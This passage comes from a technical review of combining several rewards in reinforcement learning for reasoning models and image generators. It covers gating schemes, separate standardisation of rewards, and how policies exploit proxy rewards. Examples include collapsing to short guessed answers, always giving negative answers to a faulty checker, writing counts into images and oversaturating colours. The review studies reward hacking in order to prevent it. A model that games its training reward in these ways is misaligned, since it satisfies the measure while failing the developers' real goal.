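The gate also didn't clearly improve the files that already rendered. If failed files count as zero similarity, dividing average DINOv2 similarity by the render rate gives the average for rendered files, which is about 0.87 after imitation, 0.69 with the summed reward and 0.79 with the gated one. Some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.79 may come from difficult diagrams that used to fail and now render imperfectly. There may also have been no fall, since the final model scores 0.87 on rendered files in a separate test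 on 200 diagrams.

### A length reward in mathematics

Two text-only studies examine the same problem in more detail. In the GDPO study, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. In a similar run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score dropped.

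They then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length. In a second series of runs, they gave the length reward only to short answers that were also correct. Each cell below gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, followed by the share of answers over the limit. The original model had 68.0% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of its answers.

| Length weight | GRPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO | GDPO, conditioned |
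|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.3% / 10.7% | 68.8% / 0.2% | 70.4% / 4.9% |
| 0.75 | 67.8% / 1.0% | 70.0% / 14.6% | 68.7% / 0.5% | 70.4% / 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% / 0.9% | 70.4% / 17.1% | 68.6% / 0.5% | 70.8% / 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 68.8% / 2.1% | 70.6% / 20.2% | 69.3% / 1.6% | 71.2% / 13.8% |

Without conditioning, only about 2% of answers went over the length limit, even at a quarter of the original weight. With conditioning, each reduction in weight let more answers exceed it, as a developer would expect. In that case, the weight determines only how much more reward a short correct answer gets than a long correct one.

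The accuracy gains are modest and come with more long answers. With equal weights, conditioning did not improve GRPO's average accuracy. The benefit was clearest on the AIME contest problems, the second-hardest set for the original model after Minerva. The plain length reward with GRPO and equal weights lowered AIME accuracy from 55.4% to 50.2%, while the conditioned reward with GDPO raised it to 57.7%.

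### Why the easier reward can win

Li and colleagues explain mathematically how a sum can favour the easier reward, and they found much more severe failures in their own text-only experiments. Their theory considers a single prompt with a primary reward, such as a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward, such as a short one. Each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three kinds of output:

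- An empty output earns neither reward.
- A shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary reward with probability η.
- A serious attempt earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

The number η describes how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ describes how often a serious attempt succeeds when it can't earn both. Suppose η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. The shortcut is correct 10% of the time and the serious attempt 91% of the time. But if the two rewards are added, the shortcut earns 1.10 on average and the serious attempt earns 1.01, because the shortcut always earns the auxiliary reward.

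In general, if f(primary, auxiliary) is the composite reward, the shortcut's lead is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0))

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Under Li and colleagues' first theorem, GRPO then drives the probability of the shortcut towards 1, even if the policy starts by strongly favouring serious attempts. The theorem assumes that the rule treats the two rewards symmetrically, never lowers the combined reward when either one rises, and gives a higher combined reward for earning one than for earning neither. It also replaces each random update with its average and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

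The theorem predicts the policy's eventual behavior but not how long it takes to get there. In one calculation, the policy began with a 45% chance of a serious attempt and a 5% chance of the shortcut. Serious attempts became more common at first, and the shortcut took about 10,000 updates to reach 99%. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on a flawed pair of rewards. For most of the run, its accuracy matched that of a model trained on correctness alone, but it then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the other model.

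Whether the shortcut counts as reward hacking depends on what people want. If they care only about the primary reward, the shortcut is reward hacking whenever a serious attempt has any chance of success. If they also value the auxiliary reward, with true weights w_P on the primary reward and w_A on the auxiliary, it is reward hacking only when ρw_P > w_A. A user who mainly wants brevity might reasonably prefer the shortcut.

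### How standardisation erases a small weight

A small weight on the auxiliary reward should help because it breaks the symmetry the theorem assumes, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes difficulty on hard prompts.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a problem and all are wrong, but two are short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Subtracting the mean (0.025) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.043) gives the short answers an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. A weight of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because brevity is the only term that varies within the group and the division cancels its weight.

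Such groups are common when a task is hard. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. When one of these groups includes both short and long answers, the update favours the short ones.

Li and colleagues calculated which weights are safe in their simplified model when no output can earn both rewards. If serious attempts succeed 70% of the time, the auxiliary weight can be up to 0.88 of the primary weight. At 50%, the limit is 0.52 or 0.29, depending on the starting policy. At 20%, even a ratio of 0.001 is unsafe. A training set with a wide range of difficulty may therefore have no single safe weight.

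If the algorithm subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a small weight still limits the term's influence. The two short answers would have an advantage of 0.075 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.00075 with a weight of 0.001. In the simplified model, the serious attempt then wins whenever the ratio of weights is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested this version of GRPO only with equal weights, and it collapsed there too. Testing a small weight without the division would be a useful comparison, particularly because both SVG projects already omit that step.

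### Trust-Anchored Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays for the auxiliary reward only when the output also earns a chosen main reward, which they call the anchor. For two rewards the formula is

R = R_P (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. If every answer in a group is wrong, all rewards are zero and the group has no effect on the update. Li and colleagues prove that in their model the serious attempt now wins for any positive λ, provided it sometimes succeeds. In one experiment, values of λ from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 25% and 28%, compared with 12% for an equally weighted sum.

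This is the same as Liu and colleagues' conditioned length reward except for a constant factor, which standard GRPO cancels. Their total reward is R_P(1 + wR_A), where w is the weight on length. Li and colleagues add the theory, much harder tests and a procedure for choosing the anchor.

That procedure trains a separate copy of the starting model on each reward for 300 steps. It then measures how far each copy has moved from the original, using the KL divergence per token on the copy's own outputs, and selects the reward that caused the least movement. The reasoning is that an exploitable reward tends to produce behaviour that was very rare at the start, such as giving the same answer to every question. The original's outputs would hardly ever contain that behaviour, so measuring the divergence on them could miss it.

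The procedure chose correctness in every test. On mathematics, the copies trained on an auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness. But small movement is not a reliable sign that a reward is trustworthy. A term that every rollout already satisfies, or that none does, produces no advantages, so a copy trained on it would barely move and the procedure might choose that term as the anchor. In most projects the developer already knows which goal comes first and can skip the extra runs.

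### The main experiment

Li and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on difficult mathematics problems, with answers limited to 512 tokens. One auxiliary reward was for answers under 200 tokens, which some correct solutions can satisfy. The other simulated a faulty checker by rewarding any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the problems have one. The table gives pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct:

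| Training reward | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 14.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 48.1% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 2.6% | 22.0% | 4.1% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 20.2% | 4.0% | 21.3% | **61.6%** |
| Each reward standardised separately | 15.1% | 3.3% | 21.7% | 2.1% |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 45.3% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 63.2% |

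With the equal sum and the brevity reward, both models ended up writing answers of about nine tokens, which consisted of a guessed number and its formatting. With the negative-answer reward, nearly every answer was negative.

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in one case out of four, in which the 4-billion-parameter model mostly ignored the negative-answer reward. They failed for the smaller model with that reward and for both models with the brevity reward. Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but none prevented it.

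Multiplying the two rewards didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues tested taking the smaller of the two, which is the same as multiplying when each reward is 0 or 1. With the brevity reward, this also led to nine-token guesses. A correct long solution earned nothing, so a lucky guess was probably the easiest way to earn anything. Trust-Anchored Gating still gives a correct long answer half the reward. Multiplying is less risky in the flowchart reward because a file that doesn't render is useless to the user, whereas a long correct solution is still useful.

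Compared with the starting models, the brevity result isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because the equal sum left the smaller model's pass@4 almost unchanged and raised the larger model's from 7.6% to 22.0%. Both models' starting scores were unusually low, probably because many solutions hit the token limit. A 30-billion-parameter model in the same study solved 5.0% of the problems with a 512-token limit and 67.8% with 8,192 tokens. The brevity reward mainly prevented an improvement that correctness alone would have produced, while the negative-answer reward made both models clearly worse than before.

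With the brevity reward, gating shortened answers by 33% and 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but pass@4 was 3 to 5 points lower. The drop was larger for two Llama models with a 128-token target, whose accuracy fell from 76.6% with correctness alone to 65.7% and 62.7% with gating. For the larger Llama model, an equal sum gave an accuracy somewhere between 55% and 62%, so gating had little advantage there.

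A KL penalty was no substitute. With the equal sum, both models still collapsed at β = 0.01 and hardly learned anything at β = 1.

### Why separate standardisation helped in one study and failed in the other

Liu and colleagues found that standardising each reward separately (GDPO) improved on GRPO, but in Li and colleagues' experiments the same idea collapsed in all four cases. The difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the algorithms. In Liu and colleagues' length test, even plain GRPO with an equally weighted sum of rewards kept its average accuracy, so GDPO had no severe collapse to prevent.

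Their model could already solve many of the problems, and a 4,000-token limit leaves room for a full solution. Most groups would therefore have contained some correct answers, and a correct answer could usually also earn the length reward. By contrast, Li and colleagues' models initially got about 5% to 7% of single answers right and had to finish within 200 tokens to earn the brevity reward. When every answer in a group is wrong, separate standardisation removes the correctness term and leaves the brevity term at full strength.

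Li and colleagues' own calculations support this. Suppose the policy already makes serious attempts most of the time, and these succeed with probability ρ = 0.9. In groups of eight, separate standardisation keeps the policy making serious attempts if η is above 0.18. If ρ is 0.8, η must be above 0.49. The method therefore protects the main goal only when the task is manageable and the two rewards are easy to earn together.

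The weights may also have mattered. GDPO applies its weights after standardising, so a weight of 0.1 would reduce the advantage of the short answers in the all-wrong group from 1.73 to 0.17, before the final step that rescales the whole batch. If the weighted rewards were summed before standardising, the advantage would stay at 1.73. Li and colleagues gave the separately standardised rewards equal weights, so they didn't test the effect of a smaller weight. It would slow the drift towards short answers, but nothing in the all-wrong groups would counter that drift.

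### A gate with partial credit

A correctness gate can be partial. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a text-only, 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One was F1, which measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Another rewarded answers supported by the retrieved documents, and the other three penalised too many searches, repeated searches and malformed requests.

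By about step 1,000, the training score had risen to roughly 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Outputs later became very long and the run collapsed. Doubling the maximum length didn't prevent another collapse, so Verma blamed the reward's structure.

The replacement multiplies the four auxiliary terms by a smooth gate:

R = F1 + g × (auxiliary terms), with g = F1 / (1 + exp(−F1))

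The gate g is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. This partial credit helps because two partly correct answers can now earn different rewards for how well they used their sources. Verma argues that a smooth gate is better because it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward.

Because the gate also multiplies the penalties, a wrong answer loses nothing for twenty pointless searches, so the reward doesn't discourage them on questions the model can't answer. The penalties also have to stay small, because a perfect answer with total penalties below about −1.37 would score lower than a completely wrong one.

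In Verma's later comparisons, a run without the gate did not collapse but performed worse, and a run that rewarded only F1 collapsed into excessive searching. The design may therefore work because it combines the gate with the auxiliary terms. Verma also tried four versions that standardised each term separately, and none beat the gated reward. This is weak evidence against separate standardisation, since one version crashed, one ran out of memory and one has no recorded score.

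The whole account is best read as a detailed case study. Two evaluations of Verma's best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference.

### Where gates fail

A gate can't guide a policy whose outputs almost never pass it. If one file in ten renders, 66% of groups of four contain no rendered file, so every reward in them is zero. These groups contribute nothing to training, though that is still better than training the policy to draw blank canvases. With 64 rollouts per group, only about 0.1% of groups contain no rendered file, but training takes much more compute. Verma recommends imitation training, partial credit or easier examples before adding a strict gate. Yan and colleagues' model had already had imitation training, and 27% of its files then rendered even on hard diagrams.

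Gates also require an order of importance, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover several equally important goals. For example, a developer could reward a flowchart's visual fidelity only when its structural accuracy is at least 0.9. Layout would then have no effect on the reward in a group whose structure scores range from 0.6 to 0.8, even if one drawing is far easier to read. The threshold also makes the reward jump, so a file that scores 0.90 on structure could receive a much higher reward than one that scores 0.89. When two qualities matter equally, it seems better to gate both on something every usable output needs, such as rendering and containing the required labels, and then weight them against each other.

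The most serious weakness is a gate that the policy can exploit, because passing it unlocks every other reward. If Egashira and colleagues' faulty checker, which accepted any output containing the word "python", were used as a correctness gate, nonsense containing that word would pass and earn extra reward for being short. The render gate has a milder version of this fault, since a blank canvas passes it and only the subtraction keeps the reward at zero. A drawing with a few empty boxes also passes and may score slightly above the blank canvas. Developers can add a veto, which cancels positive reward when a detector finds a known exploit, but it can't catch an exploit that nobody has noticed yet.

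## Reward hacking in image generation

Unnoticed reward hacking is a particular risk when a model generates images from captions, because there is usually no correct image to compare with the output. Developers instead score the output with other neural networks, and the image model can learn to exploit their errors.

### Kinds of reward

Preference models predict which of two images people would choose. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used two common ones, Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2) and PickScore. Both are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. HPSv2 was trained on annotators' comparisons of images from many different generators, and PickScore on ratings by users of a web app who had requested the images themselves. A third preference model, *ImageReward* (2023), was trained on 137,000 pairs compared by experts.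 The simpler LAION aesthetic predictor rates an image from 1 to 10 without using the prompt, so it can't penalise an attractive image for failing to match it.

Object detectors check the content more directly. Grounding DINO takes an image and a list of object names, and returns the location of each object it finds. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-R1*, turned this into a reward for text-to-image training. If the prompt lists objects without numbers or positions, the reward is the share of them that the detector finds. If it gives numbers, the reward is the share of objects that appear in the right number. If it gives a spatial relation, the reward is

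R = 0.6 × spatial score + 0.4 × share of objects found

For the prompt "a dog to the left of a cat", an image with both animals on the wrong sides scores 0.4, and one with the dog clearly on the left scores 1. The background and the animals' anatomy don't affect the score as long as the detector still recognises the animals. A second dog may not lower the score either, because the prompt doesn't specify a number.

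Question-answering rewards can also check attributes such as colour. For "a red dog and a yellow cat", Jiang and colleagues ask a model about "a red dog?" and "a yellow cat?" separately, and average the results of

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Their output reward model (ORM) applies the same formula to a single question about the whole prompt. It is a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer yes only if the image matches the prompt perfectly.

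### Early exploits

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the DDPO algorithm, reported some of the first clear examples. In one test, the vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how fully the description covered the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the policy learned to write the number into the picture. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA apparently took the count from the writing, much as CLIP rewarded Rodriguez and colleagues' policy for writing out its prompt.

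Other changes are harder to classify. With prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the images matched the text much better after training, but nearly all became more like cartoons. The paper suggests this happened because such scenes are more often drawn than photographed, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. Only the second explanation involves a fault in the reward, and a user with no preference for photographs might not mind the change in either case.

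The same project also trained on ImageReward while tracking the LAION aesthetic score as an early form of held-out measure. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. The researchers had no general remedy, so they manually picked the last checkpoint before visible deterioration for their example images.

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, uses a reward that is a differentiable function of the image, so it can calculate directly how each parameter of the generator affects the reward, without reinforcement learning. On the LAION aesthetic score, this was more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The images improved at first, but the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Replacing reinforcement learning with a different optimiser therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking.

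Clark and colleagues also measured how much of a gain on one preference model carries over to another. Their starting model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged 0.270 on HPSv2. Training on HPSv2 raised this to 0.347, while training on PickScore raised it to 0.288, a gain less than a quarter as large. Some of the difference may reflect real qualities that only HPSv2 measures. But they observed that training on HPSv2 generally made images more colourful and less photorealistic, so it is hard to treat the whole gain as an improvement in quality.

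### Loss of variety

Clark and colleagues regarded the collapse to one picture as a sign of deficient rewards. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes this and argues that collapse follows from maximising expected reward at all. For a single prompt, the expected reward is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The expected reward is an average of the rewards of individual images y, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If one image scores even slightly above the rest, the best policy generates only that image. A more accurate reward would change which image that is, but the best policy would still generate only one unless several images tied exactly for the highest reward.

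The argument also explains why one of Clark and colleagues' remedies failed. They randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the reward network, hoping that a less predictable score would be harder to exploit. But the average of these random scores is itself a fixed reward, with its own highest-scoring image.

Another experiment added a term for differences between images in the same batch. This addresses the argument, since variety is a property of a set of images, not of any single one. However, the term also counts unwanted differences in style as variety. With a large weight, it made the images more varied but also overly stylised, and lowered the aesthetic score.

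The theorem describes unrestricted optimisation, so a short or restrained run may still produce varied images. A KL penalty, for example, leaves some probability on every image that the reference model can draw. Jiang and colleagues found that the training setup also matters. They measured variety across ten images per prompt with the Vendi Score, which roughly counts how many of the images are distinct. When they used GRPO to train their generator to draw directly from the prompt, the score fell from 6.98 to 6.26. When the model first wrote a description of the scene and training covered both stages, the score rose to 8.20, because different descriptions led to different pictures.

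Loss of variety remains a concern with more recent methods. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues) describes models that achieve high preference scores while producing images in a single style or with widespread overexposure. Whether this is strictly reward hacking depends on the true goal, because a user who wants one good poster loses little, while one who asks for ten alternatives gets a worse product.

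### One generator, four rewards

These early reports used different models and rewards, which makes them hard to compare. Hong and colleagues avoided this by starting every run from the same generator, Janus-Pro-1B. Their four rewards were HPS, Grounding DINO, the ORM, and the sum of HPS and Grounding DINO. They found similar trends with the 7-billion-parameter version.

Each reward mainly improved the measures most like itself. HPS raised preference and aesthetic scores but reduced agreement with the prompt. Grounding DINO also raised the ORM's score, since both depend on recognising objects, but didn't improve HPS, the aesthetic score or a separate measure of image quality.

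The flaws in the images depended on the reward. Optimising for HPS produced saturated, unnatural colours. Optimising for Grounding DINO produced bare scenes centred on the requested objects, and both Grounding DINO and the ORM often led to duplicated or distorted objects. If Hong and colleagues' detector reward works like Jiang and colleagues', the duplicates and bare scenes are easy to explain, because the reward doesn't penalise an extra cow when the prompt doesn't specify a number and doesn't increase for a detailed background.

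Adding Grounding DINO to HPS didn't fix the oversaturation, probably because colour has little effect on the detector's score, so it does little to offset HPS's bias toward vivid images. All four rewards also left structural artifacts, such as malformed bodies and merged objects.

Newer preference models haven't clearly solved the colour problem. *HPSv3* (2025) draws on a much larger dataset of 1.08 million text-image pairs, including images from recent generators. But *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports that training on HPSv3 still tends to exaggerate saturation and contrast, sometimes with implausible colours and geometry. The paper's proposed alternative, also called DiT-Reward, preserved the overall structure better under matched training settings, but it had other faults, including muted colours, unrequested faces and weaker agreement with the prompt.

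### A fault that most rewards miss

To find out why artifacts persisted, Hong and colleagues tested the rewards on pairs of images, one with artifacts and one without. The table shows how often each reward gave the clean image the higher score. Random guessing would give 0.50.

| Reward | Share of pairs in which it preferred the clean image |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 0.42 |
| HPS | 0.53 |
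| ImageReward | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | **0.80** |

HPS did barely better than chance. The aesthetic score did slightly worse than chance, perhaps because elaborate pictures look more artistic but also contain more places for mistakes, so training on it might even encourage artifacts. ImageReward did better, which shows that a preference model can detect some of these faults.

Hong and colleagues added their own reward, ArtifactReward, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, to judge whether an image contains artifacts. The model is asked a yes-or-no question, and the reward is the probability of "no" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no". They used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question rather than retrain the model. An automatic procedure collected images that the model misjudged with the current wording, generated criticisms and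 revised versions of the question, and kept the versions that gave the correct labels the highest probability. The original question asked only about unrealistic artifacts. A later version tells the model to look for lighting, object placement and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the results on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, many of which require background knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o, a separate vision-language model, rates each image. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter generator, first without and then with ArtifactReward. The T2I-R1 row uses Jiang and colleagues' combination of HPS, Grounding DINO and a question-answering model.

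| Training reward | Agreement with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.416 → 0.426 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 → 0.447 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.442 → 0.467 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.478 → 0.478 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
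| T2I-R1 | 0.466 → 0.495 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

Training on HPS alone is the clearest case of reward hacking in the strict sense. It made the 7-billion-parameter model worse overall than before training, and the model's average scores also fell on the two other benchmarks that Hong and colleagues used. The smaller generator, however, improved slightly on one of those benchmarks. Models trained on the other rewards had visible faults, but their overall scores mostly held steady or rose.

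ArtifactReward raised realism in every row. Its drawback is clearest with HPS, where aesthetic quality fell by 0.072, erasing about 70% of the model's earlier gain on that measure. Hong and colleagues consider this an expected result of toning down exaggerated colours. That is plausible, but GPT-4o may be somewhat biased towards vivid images, as HPS is, in which case part of the apparent loss would come from removing an exploit. Human ratings would help to distinguish this from a real loss of quality.

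The overall score also depends on WISE's own weights, which are 0.7 for agreement with the prompt, 0.2 for realism and 0.1 for aesthetic quality. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO raises the overall score by 0.006. If realism and aesthetic quality were each weighted 0.15, adding it would instead lower the score by about 0.002. A developer who cares as much about attractive images as about realistic ones might reasonably leave ArtifactReward out of that combination or give it a smaller weight.

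### When another term helps

Adding a reward term helps if it penalises a flaw that the others miss. For example, HPS drops only slightly when an object is missing, whereas Grounding DINO detects the absence. On WISE, the model trained on both rewards scored higher in all three categories than the models trained on either one alone. If no term responds to a flaw, as may happen with a cow's fifth leg, no choice of weights will discourage it. If the fifth leg also raises one term by making the picture slightly more striking, and the other terms stay the same, the total reward increases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described this problem of omitted attributes, and adding more scores doesn't solve it if they all omit the same attribute.

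Combining rewards may not prevent reward hacking if they favour similar images, as Clark and colleagues' largest run shows. They combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05, chosen by looking at sample images. The weights differ so widely because the gradients of the three rewards have very different sizes. The trained model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the original succeeded less than half the time. But it also produced elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. All three scores are built on versions of CLIP and learned from human judgements of images, so it isn't surprising that none of them prevented this.

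*Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* found that preference models built on CLIP and the similar model BLIP score highly detailed, attractive images too low. The two findings may be compatible, because a score can rank finished images badly and still favour extra detail within the range a particular generator can reach.

Jiang and colleagues tested reward combinations more directly, and averaged the rewards partly to stop the policy from exploiting any single one. They trained Janus-Pro-7B on 6,786 prompts and measured how well it followed new prompts. Eight graduate students also ranked images from four of the models on visual appeal alone, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last.

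| Training reward | Colours | Spatial relations | Complex prompts | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.636 | 0.206 | 0.356 | – |
| HPS | 0.813 | 0.238 | 0.390 | – |
| Grounding DINO | 0.742 | 0.304 | 0.387 | – |
| Question answering | 0.817 | 0.297 | 0.405 | 0.22 |
| ORM | 0.782 | 0.330 | 0.396 | 1.78 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.821 | 0.319 | 0.401 | 1.94 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + question answering | 0.813 | 0.338 | 0.399 | **2.06** |
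| All four | 0.760 | 0.280 | 0.392 | – |

The model trained on question answering alone had the best score on complex prompts and one of the best on colours, yet the students nearly always ranked it last. This is a rare direct comparison between automatic scores and human rankings. In the paper's text, the other single reward in the human study is Grounding DINO, not the ORM, so the table may have the wrong labels. Either way, both combinations beat both single rewards. The students didn't rate the untrained model, so the study can't show whether any of the rewards made the images less appealing.

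The last row suggests that adding more reward terms doesn't always help. The ORM worked well alone, but adding it as a fourth term lowered all six of the benchmark's scores, three of which appear above. Jiang and colleagues don't explain why. The ORM overlaps with the detector and the question-answering model, so it adds little new information, but that alone wouldn't explain such a drop. Some of the drop could also be chance, since there is only one result for each combination.

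The scale of each reward may matter too. HPSv2 scores fall in a narrow range, and Clark and colleagues' best model gained only 0.084 over the starting model, whereas missing one of two objects lowers the detector's score by 0.5. When the two scores are simply averaged, the detector's score therefore determines which images rank highest in most groups where some images lack an object. When every image contains the right objects, the detector's scores are all equal, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences in HPS. This might explain why Hong and colleagues' combined reward still produced oversaturated images even though HPS contributed little to the total.

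### ArtifactReward is also a proxy

ArtifactReward may only give the model another reward to hack. It still prefers the flawed image in about one pair in five, and 200 images can't cover every kind of artifact. If its mistakes are systematic, training may exploit them, as it did with Egashira and colleagues' faulty checkers.

The small number of images is probably the lesser concern, because they only shaped the question, and the judgement comes from Qwen2.5-VL, which has far broader training. But ArtifactReward therefore inherits that model's weaknesses. A plain, empty scene might score well because it has few places for artifacts, just as a blank canvas passes a render check. A policy could also exploit the instruction to ignore deliberate styles by making distorted objects look like intentional art. Neither exploit appears in the reported results, but both are easy to look for.

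Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of five training rewards, using two sizes of generator, and evaluated the models on three benchmarks with other judges. One of these, EvalAlign, measures faithfulness, or how well the content of an image matches reality. The 7-billion-parameter generator scored 0.869 on it before training, 0.854 after training on HPS alone and 1.068 after training on HPS with ArtifactReward. Two other pairs of results for that generator are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error. On the third benchmark, ArtifactReward helped with four of the five rewards and made almost no difference with the fifth, which combined HPS and Grounding DINO. None of these scores was used in training, so they are good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to ArtifactReward's own scores.

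However, all three benchmarks rely on vision-language models, which may overlook the same artifacts as Qwen2.5-VL. Human ratings of the trained models' images would be the most useful additional check, but Hong and colleagues don't report any. They also don't report benchmark results for a model trained on ArtifactReward alone, which could reveal more quickly how that reward can be exploited, or for one trained with the original question, which would show how much the 200 images contributed.

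The WISE results suggest that ArtifactReward makes pictures more realistic but does little to restore the missing content. With HPS and ArtifactReward together, agreement with the prompt was 0.426, still below the untrained model's 0.434. A developer would still need a term such as Grounding DINO to restore that content. The Arena recipe in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise combines a preference score with separate content checks and a penalty for observed exploits.

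## Combining preference scores, checklists and vetoes for image generation

A reward for flowcharts can use successful rendering of the file as a gate, but a request for "a country road in an Impressionist style" has no equivalent test. The Arena recipe, from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (October 2026), is the most complete published attempt to handle such prompts. Ban and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks image generators by users' votes between pairs of images.

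They mainly trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts from Arena's users. They then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare each trained model's images with the base model's on 1,000 other prompts. They ran each comparison in both orders, counting 1 if the trained model's image won both times and 0.5 if it won once, so a win rate of 0.5 means no overall change.

### The preference score

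The first reward term is a preference model with 27 billion parameters. Ban and colleagues trained it on about 5 million votes, using the same kind of pairwise formula as Christiano and colleagues. They slightly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images so that the model would rely less on them. This is sensible because preference rewards have often led to oversaturated images.

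Training on this score alone hardly helped. The best checkpoint had a win rate of 0.507, and its images followed the prompt less well than the base model's. With the other terms included, the win rate rose from 0.537 with 10,000 votes to 0.607 with 100,000 and 0.642 with the full set. Most of the improvement came from the first 100,000 votes, which is encouraging for developers without a leaderboard of their own.

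### A checklist for what the prompt requests

The second term measures faithfulness, or whether the image contains what the prompt requests. It comes from *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The paper scored 11 commercial generators on 310 long prompts and found that popularity was a poor guide to faithfulness. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the public leaderboard but fourth of the 11 on faithfulness.

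One method uses a language model to turn each prompt into yes-or-no questions and record which questions depend on others. A vision-language model then answers them, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. If an object is missing, every question about its colour, size or position automatically fails.

For example, one prompt in the Arena recipe requests a colouring page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its checklist has 16 questions. If the skulls are missing, the questions about their size and their place in the mandala also fail, so the score is at most 13/16, or 0.81. If the mandala is missing, eight questions fail and the score is at most 0.50.

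This rule seems to matter, since in the *Arena-T2I Hard* experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model trained without it won 45.8% of comparisons against one trained with it. Replacing the prompt-specific questions with 15 generic ones also worsened the results. The judge's answers matched a human annotator's on 91.9% of 1,810 questions.

That project also offers some of the best human evidence for combining the two kinds of reward. People preferred the model trained on PickScore and the checklist to the base model in 55.9% of comparisons, and to a model trained on four preference rewards in 70.2%. When scored by the automatic judge, the four-reward model beat the base model in only 38.2% of comparisons, probably because adding more preference scores strengthened a bias the scores share.

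### A checklist for what the prompt rules out

The faithfulness checklist rewards the presence of requested things, so a policy can raise its score by making them too obvious. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained with preference and faithfulness rewards also put a solid toy horse on the table.

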